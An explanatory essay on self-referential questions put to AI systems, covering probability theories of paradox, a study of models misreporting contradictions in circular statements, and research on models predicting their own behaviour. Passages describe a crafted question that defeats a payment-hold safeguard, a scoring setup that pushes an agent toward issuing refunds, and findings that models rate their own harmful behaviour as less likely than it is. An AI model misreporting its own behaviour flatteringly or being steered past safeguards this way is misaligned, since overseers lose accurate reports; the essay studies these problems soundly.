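If the probability of $\varphi$ lies strictly between two rational numbers, the system is certain that it does.

Let $G$ be the sentence "The system assigns this sentence a probability below 30%." If $P(G)$ is below 30%, the system is certain of that and therefore certain that $G$ is true, which makes $P(G)$ 100%. If $P(G)$ is above 30%, the system is certain of that too and therefore certain that $G$ is false, which makes $P(G)$ zero. Both cases are contradictory, so $P(G)$ must be exactly 30%.

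The system cannot be certain that the figure is exactly 30%, because it would then be certain that $G$ is false. It is certain only that the figure lies between, say, 29.99% and 30.01%, and it assigns a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30%. Someone outside the system can see that the figure is exactly 30% and that $G$ is therefore false. The bystander who read the transcript of "Will you answer no to this question?" had the same advantage.

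Some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) starts from a small set of standard probability axioms that also apply to sentences about probability. It then adds the principle that if a sentence has probability 1, the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. With this principle added, the sentence "This sentence does not have probability 1" leads to a contradiction. The matching principle for probabilities below 1 also fails.

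The 2013 approach has another drawback, which *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* derives from the sentence "This sentence has a probability below 1."

1. If its probability were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so of the sentence. Its probability is therefore 1.
2. The system is then certain that the probability is above 99%, above 99.9%, and so on without end.
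3. It is also certain of the sentence itself, which puts the probability below 1.

The system therefore assigns probability 1 to there being a gap that is greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. No ordinary number meets both conditions, so the system assigns probability zero to arithmetic as people normally understand it. T#, a revision-theory system, has a similar defect, called ω-inconsistency.

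### Prices for paradoxical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. Each day a procedure sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical sentence, and the share pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The procedure is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

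Take a number $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "The price of this sentence on day $n$ is below $p$." The paradox-resistance theorem states that

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\chi_n) = p,$$

where $P_n$ gives the prices on day $n$. For $p = 0.8$, suppose the price was below 75 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence is true on each of those days, so a trader who bought a share each time would gain at least 25 cents per share, without limit. If the price was above 85 cents infinitely often, the sentence would be false each time, and a trader could profit by selling. The same reasoning works for any margin around 80 cents, however small, so the price must approach 80 cents.

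A trader who could react to the exact price would still win every time by buying below 80 cents and selling at 80 cents or above. Logical induction excludes such traders by requiring every trader's orders to change continuously with the price. An order to buy must shrink to zero before it becomes an order to sell, and the price can settle where that happens.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, compares this to being questioned by a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks what probability you assign to the claim "You will assign this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." If you grow confident that the claim is true, your confidence should fall, and if you grow confident that it is false, your confidence should rise. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the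 scanner will show it as below 80%.

The theorem concerns an endless series of similar sentences. It does not guarantee how good the price is on any particular day, and the known bounds on how fast prices converge are poor. It therefore guarantees nothing about a chatbot's answer to a single such question.

### Kripke's construction with probabilities

A system can also combine probabilities with truth-value gaps. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) extends Kripke's procedure to a set of possible situations, each with a probability. Every sentence starts without a value in every situation, and the procedure then uses the strong Kleene rules to assign values where possible. "The probability of $\varphi$ is at least $\alpha$" becomes true once the situations where $\varphi$ is true have a total probability of at least $\alpha$. It becomes false once the situations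 where $\varphi$ is false have a total probability greater than $1 - \alpha$.

Suppose there are three equally likely situations, and $\varphi$ is true in one, false in another and unsettled in the third. "The probability of $\varphi$ is at least 30%" is true and "at least 70%" is false. "At least 50%" has no value yet, since it depends on the third situation. As in Kripke's theory, sentences keep any value they are given, so the procedure reaches a least fixed point. At that point, sentences grounded in facts that don't involve truth or probability have a single probability, while the liar has only the range from 0 to 1.

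This account distinguishes ordinary uncertainty from ungroundedness, even within one sentence. Suppose a fair coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. "The coin landed heads" has a probability of 50%. "The coin landed heads or the liar is true" is true if the coin landed heads and has no value otherwise, so the account gives it a probability range of 50% to 100%. A system using this account could report a single number when the two ends of the range are equal and report the range when they differ, unless the range is 0% to 100%, in which case it could decline to answer.

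A ban on self-reference would work no better for probabilities than for truth. In Campbell-Moore's counterpart to Kripke's example of Jones and Nixon, Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, expresses little confidence in whatever the eventual winner says today. If Smith wins, the remark is about itself.

### Comparison with declining

| Approach | Always a definite answer? | Only one possible answer? | Computable? |
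|---|---|---|---|
| Declining when ungrounded | no | yes | yes, in a finite conversation |
| Reflective oracle | yes, sometimes random | no | only in the limit |
| Probability predicate of 2013 | yes | no | the proof gives no method |
| Logical inductor | yes | no | yes, but very slowly |
| Campbell-Moore's ranges | sometimes only a range | yes, for given situations | yes, in a finite case |

The three approaches that always give a definite answer also leave a choice among several systems of answers. Under the 2013 predicate, the sentence "This sentence has a probability above 50%" can have either probability 0 or probability 1. Many procedures count as logical inductors, and they can assign different probabilities to the same sentence. As with Heitzig's rule, fixing one procedure in advance means that the developer makes the choice instead of the system.

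No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, or even approximate it with a known margin of error. If one could, a program could estimate, to within a third, the probability that the oracle would answer yes about that program, and then do the opposite. The program would not need to flip any coins, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and its answer would be wrong. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations of their answers but can never compute how close it has come. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem into a game when there are finitely many queries that refer only to one another and a limit on how often each program may call the oracle. Any method of finding a Nash equilibrium of that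 game then gives the answers.

Whether a random answer is useful depends on what the user wants it for. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can lose every round, so a fair coin flip is the right move, and a player who declined to choose could not play. A random answer is less useful to someone who wants to know a fact, because a "yes" from a coin flip looks the same as a "yes" based on evidence. Asking many times would reveal the randomness but would not distinguish a program that contradicts the oracle from one that flips a coin.

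Random answers can also defeat a safeguard. In the earlier payment example, someone changed the question to "Is there a problem with this payment, and will you answer no?" If the system has found a problem and declines to answer, the company's software can hold the payment. If the system instead answers yes or no with equal probability, half of its replies are "no", and those replies don't trigger a hold.

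A single probability is easier to use than an answer chosen by coin flip, but it can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an AI system assigns 50% to the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 50%". Anyone who reads that figure knows the sentence is false, so 50% is not a fair price for a bet on it, though it would be for a bet on a coin toss.

Requiring a probability can also restore the incentive to act that declining removes. Suppose a customer-service agent must assign a probability to "You assign this sentence a probability below 50%, or you refund my order", and its training penalizes the squared error. If the agent doesn't issue the refund, any figure below 50% makes the sentence true and any other figure makes it false, so the penalty is at least 0.25. If it issues the refund, it can report 100% and incur no penalty. Developers could leave such questions out of the scoring,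 but they would first have to recognize them, and a system that can recognize them could also decline them.

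## How language models judge circular statements

A language model must recognize the right questions to decline. Bae tested whether four models can tell a real paradox from statements that refer to one another in a circle but still have a solution, such as those by Ann, Ben and Cleo. Given similar sets of statements, the models often answered that no assignment of true and false fits, a mistake Bae calls a phantom paradox.

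Self-reference itself might cause the mistake. Alternatively, models might handle self-reference as long as the references lead step by step to a value, and assume a contradiction when they don't. Bae predicted the second pattern, in which models would mistake ungrounded statements for paradoxical ones.

### The circular systems and their twins

Bae built 144 circular systems of four to six statements, in which every statement depends directly or indirectly on all the others. The prompt asks about one statement in the system. It tells the model to use only the values true and false, to consider every possible assignment, to explain its reasoning briefly and to end with one of four labels:

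- "True" if the statement is true in every consistent assignment.
- "False" if it is false in every consistent assignment.
- "Underdetermined" if it is true in some and false in others.
- "Inconsistent" if there is no consistent assignment.

Each label is the correct answer for 36 systems. The main comparison uses the 56 systems with exactly one consistent assignment, for which "inconsistent" is always wrong.

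For each circular system, Bae made a grounded twin with the same solution but no cycles. Bae put the statements in a random order, then replaced each claim that a statement makes about itself or a later statement with that claim's truth value in the solution. Suppose the order is Ben, Ann, Cleo. Ben says "Cleo's statement is false", which refers to a later statement and is correct in the solution, so it becomes "true". The other two statements stay the same. Ben's value now determines Ann's, and together they determine Cleo's.

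A constraint twin is a list of formulas, such as "not a, or b", that express the same conditions as a circular system. It has the same solution, but none of its formulas is about the truth of another.

The third comparison tests whether models do badly on circular statements only because such text is unusual. For each model, Bae looked for a version without cycles whose text had about the same probability under that model as the circular text, renaming the statements where necessary.

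### How often the models saw a contradiction

The models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on the 56 circular systems than on their grounded twins. Their accuracy was 32% on the circular systems and 72% on the twins.

| Model | "Inconsistent" on circular systems | "Inconsistent" on grounded twins | Gap in points | Correct on circular systems | Correct on grounded twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
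| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 57.1 | 17% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 43.8 | 30% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 11.6 | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 11.6 | 64% | 98% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 31.0 | 32% | 72% |

The two smallest gaps have different causes. Llama-3.2-11B labeled many systems inconsistent whether or not they contained a cycle, and its gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Qwen rarely made the mistake, and its gap was significant. Some of Qwen's other failures occurred because it reached the length limit, as 11% of all its responses did. It gave no usable final answer to 18 of its 112 circular questions. Even if every unusable answer counted against Bae's prediction, the average gap would be 30.8 points.

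Half of these questions described the systems as statements that are true or false, and the other half described the same systems as registers that are on or off. The gap was 29.9 points with the first wording and 32.1 with the second, so the mistake does not depend on the word "true". It might also affect ordinary rules that refer to one another. For example, a contract might say that clause 1 applies exactly when clause 2 does, clause 2 applies exactly when clause 3 does not, and clause 3 applies exactly when clause 2 does and clause 1 does not. This is the same system as Ann, Ben and Cleo's, so clauses 1 and 2 apply and clause 3 does not, but a model reviewing the contract could wrongly report a contradiction.

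Individual answers were much less stable than the average. The models always chose the most probable next word, but small rounding differences can change which word that is, and these depend on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time, only 175 got the same label as before, although the gap was 30.5 points, close to the original figure. A user who asks one such question once therefore learns little from the answer.

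### Difficulty and unusual wording

The grounded twins are easier than the circular systems. In 21 of the 56 twins, the statement in question mentions only fixed values, so a model can evaluate it without reading the other statements. A model that failed to work through a circular system might answer "inconsistent" only because it found no solution.

The models found the constraint twins even harder than the circular systems, answering 18% correctly, but called the twins inconsistent 36.4 percentage points less often. When they got a twin wrong, they most often answered "underdetermined". Bae concludes that difficulty alone does not produce phantom paradoxes.

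However, the models rarely answered "inconsistent" about lists of formulas, even when it was correct. They gave this answer 64% of the time on the 36 circular systems with no consistent assignment, but only 16% of the time when Bae restated the same systems as constraints. Bae also gave each of the four models eight unsolvable constraint problems that had never involved self-reference, and they recognized the problem as unsolvable in only 3 of 32 cases. A struggling model seems to err toward "inconsistent" when the statements are circular and away from it when they are lists of formulas. These results support Bae's claim that circular form triggers the verdict, but they don't show that models reason better about constraints.

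The comparison with equally probable text gave a gap of 37.1 points. This is less new evidence than it appears, because the control was the grounded twin itself in 159 of the 171 matched cases. In the other 12, neither the control nor the grounded twin drew any "inconsistent" answers. For Qwen, Bae found a match for only 12 of the 56 systems. Unusual text was unlikely to explain the gap in any case, since all four models assigned the circular prompts a higher probability per token (a word or part of a word) than the grounded twins.

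### Testing groundedness separately

All of Bae's circular systems are ungrounded, and none of the grounded twins has a cycle. The main comparison therefore cannot show whether models react to the cycle or to the lack of grounding. To separate these two explanations, Bae wrote 64 self-referential items in ordinary English. They include liars, truth-tellers and pairs in which one item is grounded and the other is not. The two items in a pair have the same truth value in two-valued logic, the same word count and the same punctuation.

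The following statements are in a similar style:

- "At least one of these is the case: this statement is true, or 2+2=4."
- "At least one of these is the case: this statement is true, or this statement is false."

Both statements refer to themselves and can only be true, but only the first is grounded in strong Kleene logic. The models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often on ungrounded items than on grounded ones.

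Most of that difference came from items whose only consistent value is false. It was 37.5 points for those items and only 9.4 points, or three answers out of 32, for true ones. An example of a false item would be "Both of these are the case: this statement is true, and this statement is false." The statement describes something impossible, so it is false, and calling it false creates no contradiction. A model could easily confuse an impossible statement with a system that has no consistent assignment. Qwen labeled every ungrounded false item "inconsistent" and answered every grounded item correctly. The English result is therefore in the direction Bae's hypothesis predicts, but the true items, which test it most cleanly, provide little evidence.

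The models' verdicts can also be compared with formal theories to see which they resemble. If the verdicts depended on whether revision finds a solution, the models should rarely answer "inconsistent" for the 15 systems where revision reaches the same solution from every starting guess. On average, they gave that answer 41% of the time for these systems, compared with 47% for the other 41 systems and 14% for the grounded twins.

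The verdicts thus depend more on whether a value can be built up from known facts than on whether repeated guessing would find it. Bae did not plan this comparison in advance, and it does not show that the models follow anything like Kripke's procedure. The models may just treat it as a sign of a problem when statements depend on one another for their truth values.

### What the models' internal states show

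Bae also checked whether the models had represented the correct answer internally before they began to write. A language model processes text in layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers. Bae gave each model 64 true arithmetic statements and 64 false ones, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", and averaged the states for each group. True statements tend to score higher than false ones along the direction given by the difference between the two averages. In each model's best layer, this score separated true from false arithmetic almost perfectly.

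Bae then applied the same score to the state at the end of each question. The table shows how often a question whose correct answer is "true" scored higher than one whose correct answer is "false". A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of question | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Grounded twins settled in the first round | 0.84–0.95 |
| Grounded twins settled in later rounds | 0.36–0.71 |
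| Constraint twins | 0.52–0.60 |
| Circular systems | 0.44–0.51 |

For circular systems, the score carries no information about the answer. Two other results count against the explanation that models report a contradiction because they failed to work out the value. The score is nearly as uninformative for constraint twins, but the models seldom call those inconsistent. It is also weak for grounded twins that take more than one round to settle, but the gap in "inconsistent" answers is 31.0 points whether the twin takes one round or several.

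The measurement covers only the state before the model starts its explanation, so it misses anything the model works out while writing. A model could also represent the answer in a form that this direction does not capture. Because Bae observed the internal states without changing them, the results cannot show what causes the verdict.

Two further predictions by Bae failed. The later layers did not revise their state more for circular systems, and the models' attention over the text of those systems was slightly narrower on average, not wider.

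A program that compared internal measurements could pick out the circular member of a pair almost perfectly within a single model. But when Bae trained it on three models and tested it on the fourth, it worked for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen but failed for the other two, including Gemma, for which it nearly always picked the wrong member. A developer therefore could not rely on such a detector in a model it wasn't trained on.

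### Many false alarms

The models correctly identified 64% of the true paradoxes, but they also called 43% of the solvable circular systems inconsistent. The 43% covers all 108 solvable systems, including 52 that have several consistent assignments, as a truth-teller does. The models mislabeled those 52 about 41% of the time, nearly as often as they mislabeled systems with exactly one solution.

Bae's collection contains three times as many solvable circular systems as unsolvable ones. In that mix, about two in three "inconsistent" verdicts on circular systems were wrong. If the two kinds were equally common, about 40% would be wrong. Nobody knows how common each kind is in real conversations.

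For a chatbot that follows the grounded policy, these errors affect the explanation more than the decision. It should decline to say whether Ann's statement is true, but if it explains that the three statements contradict one another, that explanation is false, and a user who has found the solution will have reason to distrust the chatbot. Errors on grounded questions are more serious. The average model called 14% of the grounded twins inconsistent, and a chatbot that declined to answer for that reason would withhold answers it should give.

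Asking a model to restate the problem as constraints and solve them would not help much, since accuracy was even lower on constraint twins. Bae suggests passing the constraints to an external solver instead.

These results also affect how researchers should test models. Bae describes *ParaSuite*, a 2026 benchmark by Bin Chen and colleagues, as a test of whether models can identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. If a benchmark's only circular items are genuine paradoxes, a model can do well by answering "paradox" to every circular statement.

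Knights-and-knaves puzzles, about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, have the opposite weakness. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses puzzles with two islanders and exactly one solution each. A model has to name a type for each islander, so the puzzles can't show whether it would wrongly report a contradiction. A test of paradox handling needs both solvable and unsolvable sets of circular statements, along with versions that have the circularity removed.

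### Earlier tests of self-reference and paradox

Models once had trouble even with harmless self-reference. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could truthfully complete statements such as "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The correct completion is "is", because adding a word makes "is" the second-to-last word. "Sentence" looks right because it holds that position in the incomplete text. Such statements are grounded because anyone can check them by looking at the words.

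Most models did little better than chance at completing these statements or judging whether they were true. GPT-4, the best of them, judged 59% to 66% correctly, depending on the method, while people scored 89% to 93%. The main obstacle was the underlying tasks, such as counting words or finding a word's position, rather than self-reference. Most models still scored near chance when Thrush and colleagues replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" and quoted the sentence separately. GPT-4 did better without self-reference on one of the measures, which suggests that self-reference added some difficulty. These results date from January 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

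In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families 50 prompts that they call paradoxes. Nearly all are contradictory demands, such as proving that 1+1=3 while confirming that this is false. None asks for the truth value of a sentence about itself, so the experiment did not measure how models judge circular statements, although its subject sounds similar.

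Each prompt ended by asking the model to reflect on any internal sense of conflict. Another model then rated that reflection from 1 to 5 for how far it described a present, first-person feeling, and was told to ignore how the first model had handled the puzzle. Models that were first told to focus on their own focusing got higher ratings. This result is about how models describe themselves and doesn't show whether they can recognize a paradox.

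### The strongest models of late 2026

No published test of circular truth appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Bae, working alone, tested four small or medium-sized open models with one prompt format and artificially generated systems. Bae notes that closed models, or models trained to reason about knights and knaves, may behave differently.

The best current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. A system of six statements has only 64 possible assignments, which a model can check by writing them out if it has room, or by running a short program if it can run code. Qwen, the most accurate of Bae's models, was also the least likely to report a phantom paradox. Current models also solve many harder puzzles. On a set of 255 human-written puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. But every puzzle in that set has a human-confirmed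 solution, so these scores do not measure how often a model would wrongly say that a problem has none.

Skill at puzzles also may not help a model that recognizes a familiar type of paradox and stops there. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on the philosopher G. E. Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The models generally rated such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. They also responded to context. With reasoning switched on, they accepted the sentence 53 points more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

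The models' written reasoning suggests they recalled a rule about Moore's paradox instead of working out what the speaker must believe. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models separately what a speaker could say in various situations and what situation a speaker must be in after saying the sentence. The two sets of answers did not match.

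A model that had learned the rule "statements about each other's truth in a circle are paradoxical" would judge the liar correctly but get Ann, Ben and Cleo wrong. The liar is therefore a poor test of a strong model, because its training data includes many discussions of that sentence. Newly generated systems like Bae's, with their grounded twins, would be a better test, and a researcher with access to the models could run it easily.

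## How well language models predict their own answers

A question can have a grounded answer that the system cannot reliably give, as is often the case with questions about the system's own outputs. Suppose a user pastes an exam question into a chat and asks, "Which option would you pick if someone gave you only this?" A developer can find out by giving the model the exam question in a fresh conversation. The prediction is not part of that conversation, so it cannot affect the result. "The model picks B" is therefore a grounded answer, but the model may still predict its choice wrongly.

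The question "What did you say earlier?" also has a definite answer, which the model can find in the transcript. The transcript is not enough to answer "Why did you say that?", but a developer can replace part of that question with one about a different prompt, such as "Would you have said it without the hint?"

"What will you answer now?" has no settled answer, because either "blue" or "green" would be a correct reply. The question resembles the truth-teller sentence ("This sentence is true"), whereas "Will you answer no?" resembles the liar sentence ("This sentence is false").

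A question about how a model would respond to another prompt has a fixed answer only if the model's prediction is not in its context when it responds to that prompt. Suppose a user asks a customer-service agent, "If I send a photo of the damage, will you refund my order?" The agent says yes, and the user sends the photo in the same conversation. The agent now has its own "yes" in its context when it decides, so the prediction may make a refund more likely. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) state that self-prediction experiments assume that asking a model about its behavior does not change that behavior.

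### Sampling makes it a question about probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word. At higher temperatures, "What would you answer?" often has no single correct reply, because two runs of the same question can give different answers.

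Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is therefore "a" 70% of the time. Predicting "a" is the model's best possible guess, but it will be wrong in three runs out of ten. The probability is fixed, though the answer varies between runs, so the model should report "a, about 70% of the time."

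Models can get such probabilities badly wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a small programming task was to call at least one function from a list of built-ins. It estimated 92%, reasoning that it would very likely use `max`. Only one of its five sampled programs called a listed function. Five samples give a rough estimate, but if the true rate were 92%, the probability of a result that low would be about 1 in 5,000.

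### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. They described a hypothetical prompt to models and asked them to predict a simple property of the answer they would give, such as its second letter or whether a number would be even. Because the question was about a property, a model could not succeed just by answering the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

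At first, the models predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior for comparison. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% versus 36.6%), and training on more examples did not close the gap.

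In a further experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. This suggests the model was doing more than recalling facts about itself from training.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out its answer and then identifies the property in question. A model cannot compose a whole movie review internally before writing its first word, which would explain why the method failed for long outputs, such as when the model had to predict the sentiment of a review it would write. The advantage also disappeared for predictions of whether a model would change its answer after a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama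 correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Newer tests

Some later studies also find an advantage. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models that had no special training. When asked for, say, the fourth word of their answer to a prompt, the models were right about 38% to 60% of the time. Across all the tasks, they predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This test is weaker than Binder and colleagues' because the other models had learned nothing about the model they were predicting.

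Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, the explanations reduced prediction errors by between 11% and 37%.

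Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The models' own explanations removed more errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. This difference is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations made predictions worse, leading all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

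Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no advantage. They looked for odd behavior in responses to real user prompts, edited the prompts and measured what changed. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were called `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 when they were called `a` and `b`. Each test question asked whether such an edit would change a behavior. The correct answer was yes if the behavior's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15. The test excluded cases in between.

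Researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen's behavior, then did the same with questions about Llama's. After training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, did about as well as the trained models or better.

Zeng and colleagues also found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behavior. Their Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although models in another pair were better at predicting themselves. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a math problem. Adding a short misleading statement to the problem changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini's in all ten. When asked beforehand whether the edit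 would change their answer, both models said no.

Blandfort and Pawar asked about general tendencies, such as how often a model would give up a correct answer in each school subject if a user objected. They compared the models' predictions with measured rates on nine behavioral tests, using a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
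|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect fairly well how AI assistants behave in general, but little of how each model differs from other assistants. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no detectable improvement over smaller models.

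### Why the tests disagree

The results disagree partly because the questions differ. A model may already represent the second letter of a short answer when it reads the prompt, but a tendency across thousands of situations isn't present in any single run. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on newer models, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation for its general self-descriptions barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

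The studies also use different comparisons:

| Study | What the model does | Compared with | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | predicts a property of a short answer | another model trained on the same behavior | 13 to 17 points for Llama and GPT-4o |
| Naphade and colleagues | predicts a word or a later choice, among other tasks | untrained models | yes, on average |
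| Mayne and colleagues | explains an answer | other models' explanations | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | predicts the effect of a prompt edit | another model trained on the same behavior | none found |
| Zeng and colleagues | predicts how likely an edit is to change an answer | another trained model | only in some pairs |
| Blandfort and Pawar | predicts its general tendencies | questions about AI agents in general | none found |

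Even experiments on the same pair of models can give opposite results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, among other things, whether removing a hint from a prompt would change the answer. They found that models explained themselves better than other models explained them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, that experiment used the same two models as theirs. They are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model must learn how the target generally behaves before any private information can help. Hints all work similarly, so the model could learn the target's general behavior quickly, whereas real prompts vary much more.

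A model can also predict its own answers better than other models do for reasons other than self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another objection, that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. If that is the whole explanation, a closely related model could predict the model's answers nearly as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'.

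In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard, under which introspection requires both privileged access and an internal representation of the model's other representations. They reexamined experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require privileged access.

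Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often did, but they also reported tampering when merely told in the prompt that they were obsessed with some topic. The models may have detected only that something was unusual, not that their internal state had been changed. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' result could show privileged access, but a model that internally simulates its own answer would not meet their second condition. An accurate simulation would be enough for a chatbot that only has to say what it would answer.

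#### Training changes the model it describes

Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior, so what it learns about itself may be out of date by the end of training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. After training, Llama-3.3-70B partly described its old behavior, while Gemma-4-31B's behavior had hardly changed. A developer could measure the new behavior and train again, hoping that the model's self-description will still be correct afterward. Karvonen and colleagues instead penalized changes in ordinary behavior during training. This kept the model almost unchanged outside the follow-up questions but did not make its predictions more accurate.

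### Running the model instead of asking it

A question about what the system would answer to another prompt has a grounded answer, but without further evidence the honest reply is "I don't know" or a guess labeled as one. Binder and colleagues note that one could run the model on the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about edited prompts. A chatbot that can start fresh runs could report, "I picked B in 24 of 30 runs."

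The fresh runs need the same model version, instructions, tools and temperature as the situation the user is asking about. There also need to be enough of them. If a model picks B in half of 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be up to about 18 percentage points higher or lower. With 400 runs, the margin is about 5 points.

When a situation is too expensive or too dangerous to run, such as a long task with access to real accounts, the system needs an error rate for its predictions, measured on similar questions. A raw percentage can mislead. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a model whose answers change under only 5% of edits could score 95% by always predicting "no change", without being able to tell which edits matter. They therefore count only the improvement over a simple rule like this.

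Accuracy on one kind of question does not carry over reliably to others, so an error rate for predicting second letters is little help in estimating the error rate for questions about refunds or refusals. A developer who can't test a model directly for harmful behavior would do better to use measurements from a similar model, or to ask how AI agents in general would behave, than to rely on the model's assurance that it would not behave that way. The developer should also measure the error rate again whenever the model is retrained or its instructions change.

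## Checking a question for groundedness before answering

Language models often misjudge circular statements, but a chatbot does not have to rely on the model's answer. The model could translate the statements into formulas, and ordinary software, which applies the rules of logic reliably, could evaluate them. The following procedure is a proposal, and no published system appears to run all of it.

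```
check(question, conversation):
    extract the statement asked about (the query) and
        every statement it leads to, as formulas
    draw an arrow from each statement to each one it mentions
    find the loops
    enter the checked facts; set everything else to unknown
    repeat
        re-evaluate every formula by the strong Kleene rules
    until nothing changes

    if the query is true:   return GROUNDED TRUE
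    if the query is false:  return GROUNDED FALSE
    if there are no loops:  report a missing fact or a bad translation

    fill in the settled values; keep what the query still depends on
    count its consistent assignments, stopping at two
    none:  return NO CONSISTENT ASSIGNMENT
    one:   return EXACTLY ONE, BUT UNGROUNDED
    two:   return SEVERAL
```

The search for loops checks the earlier steps. In a finite set of statements without loops, every statement gets a value once the facts are entered. If the query is still unknown in such a set, there was an error before the evaluation began.

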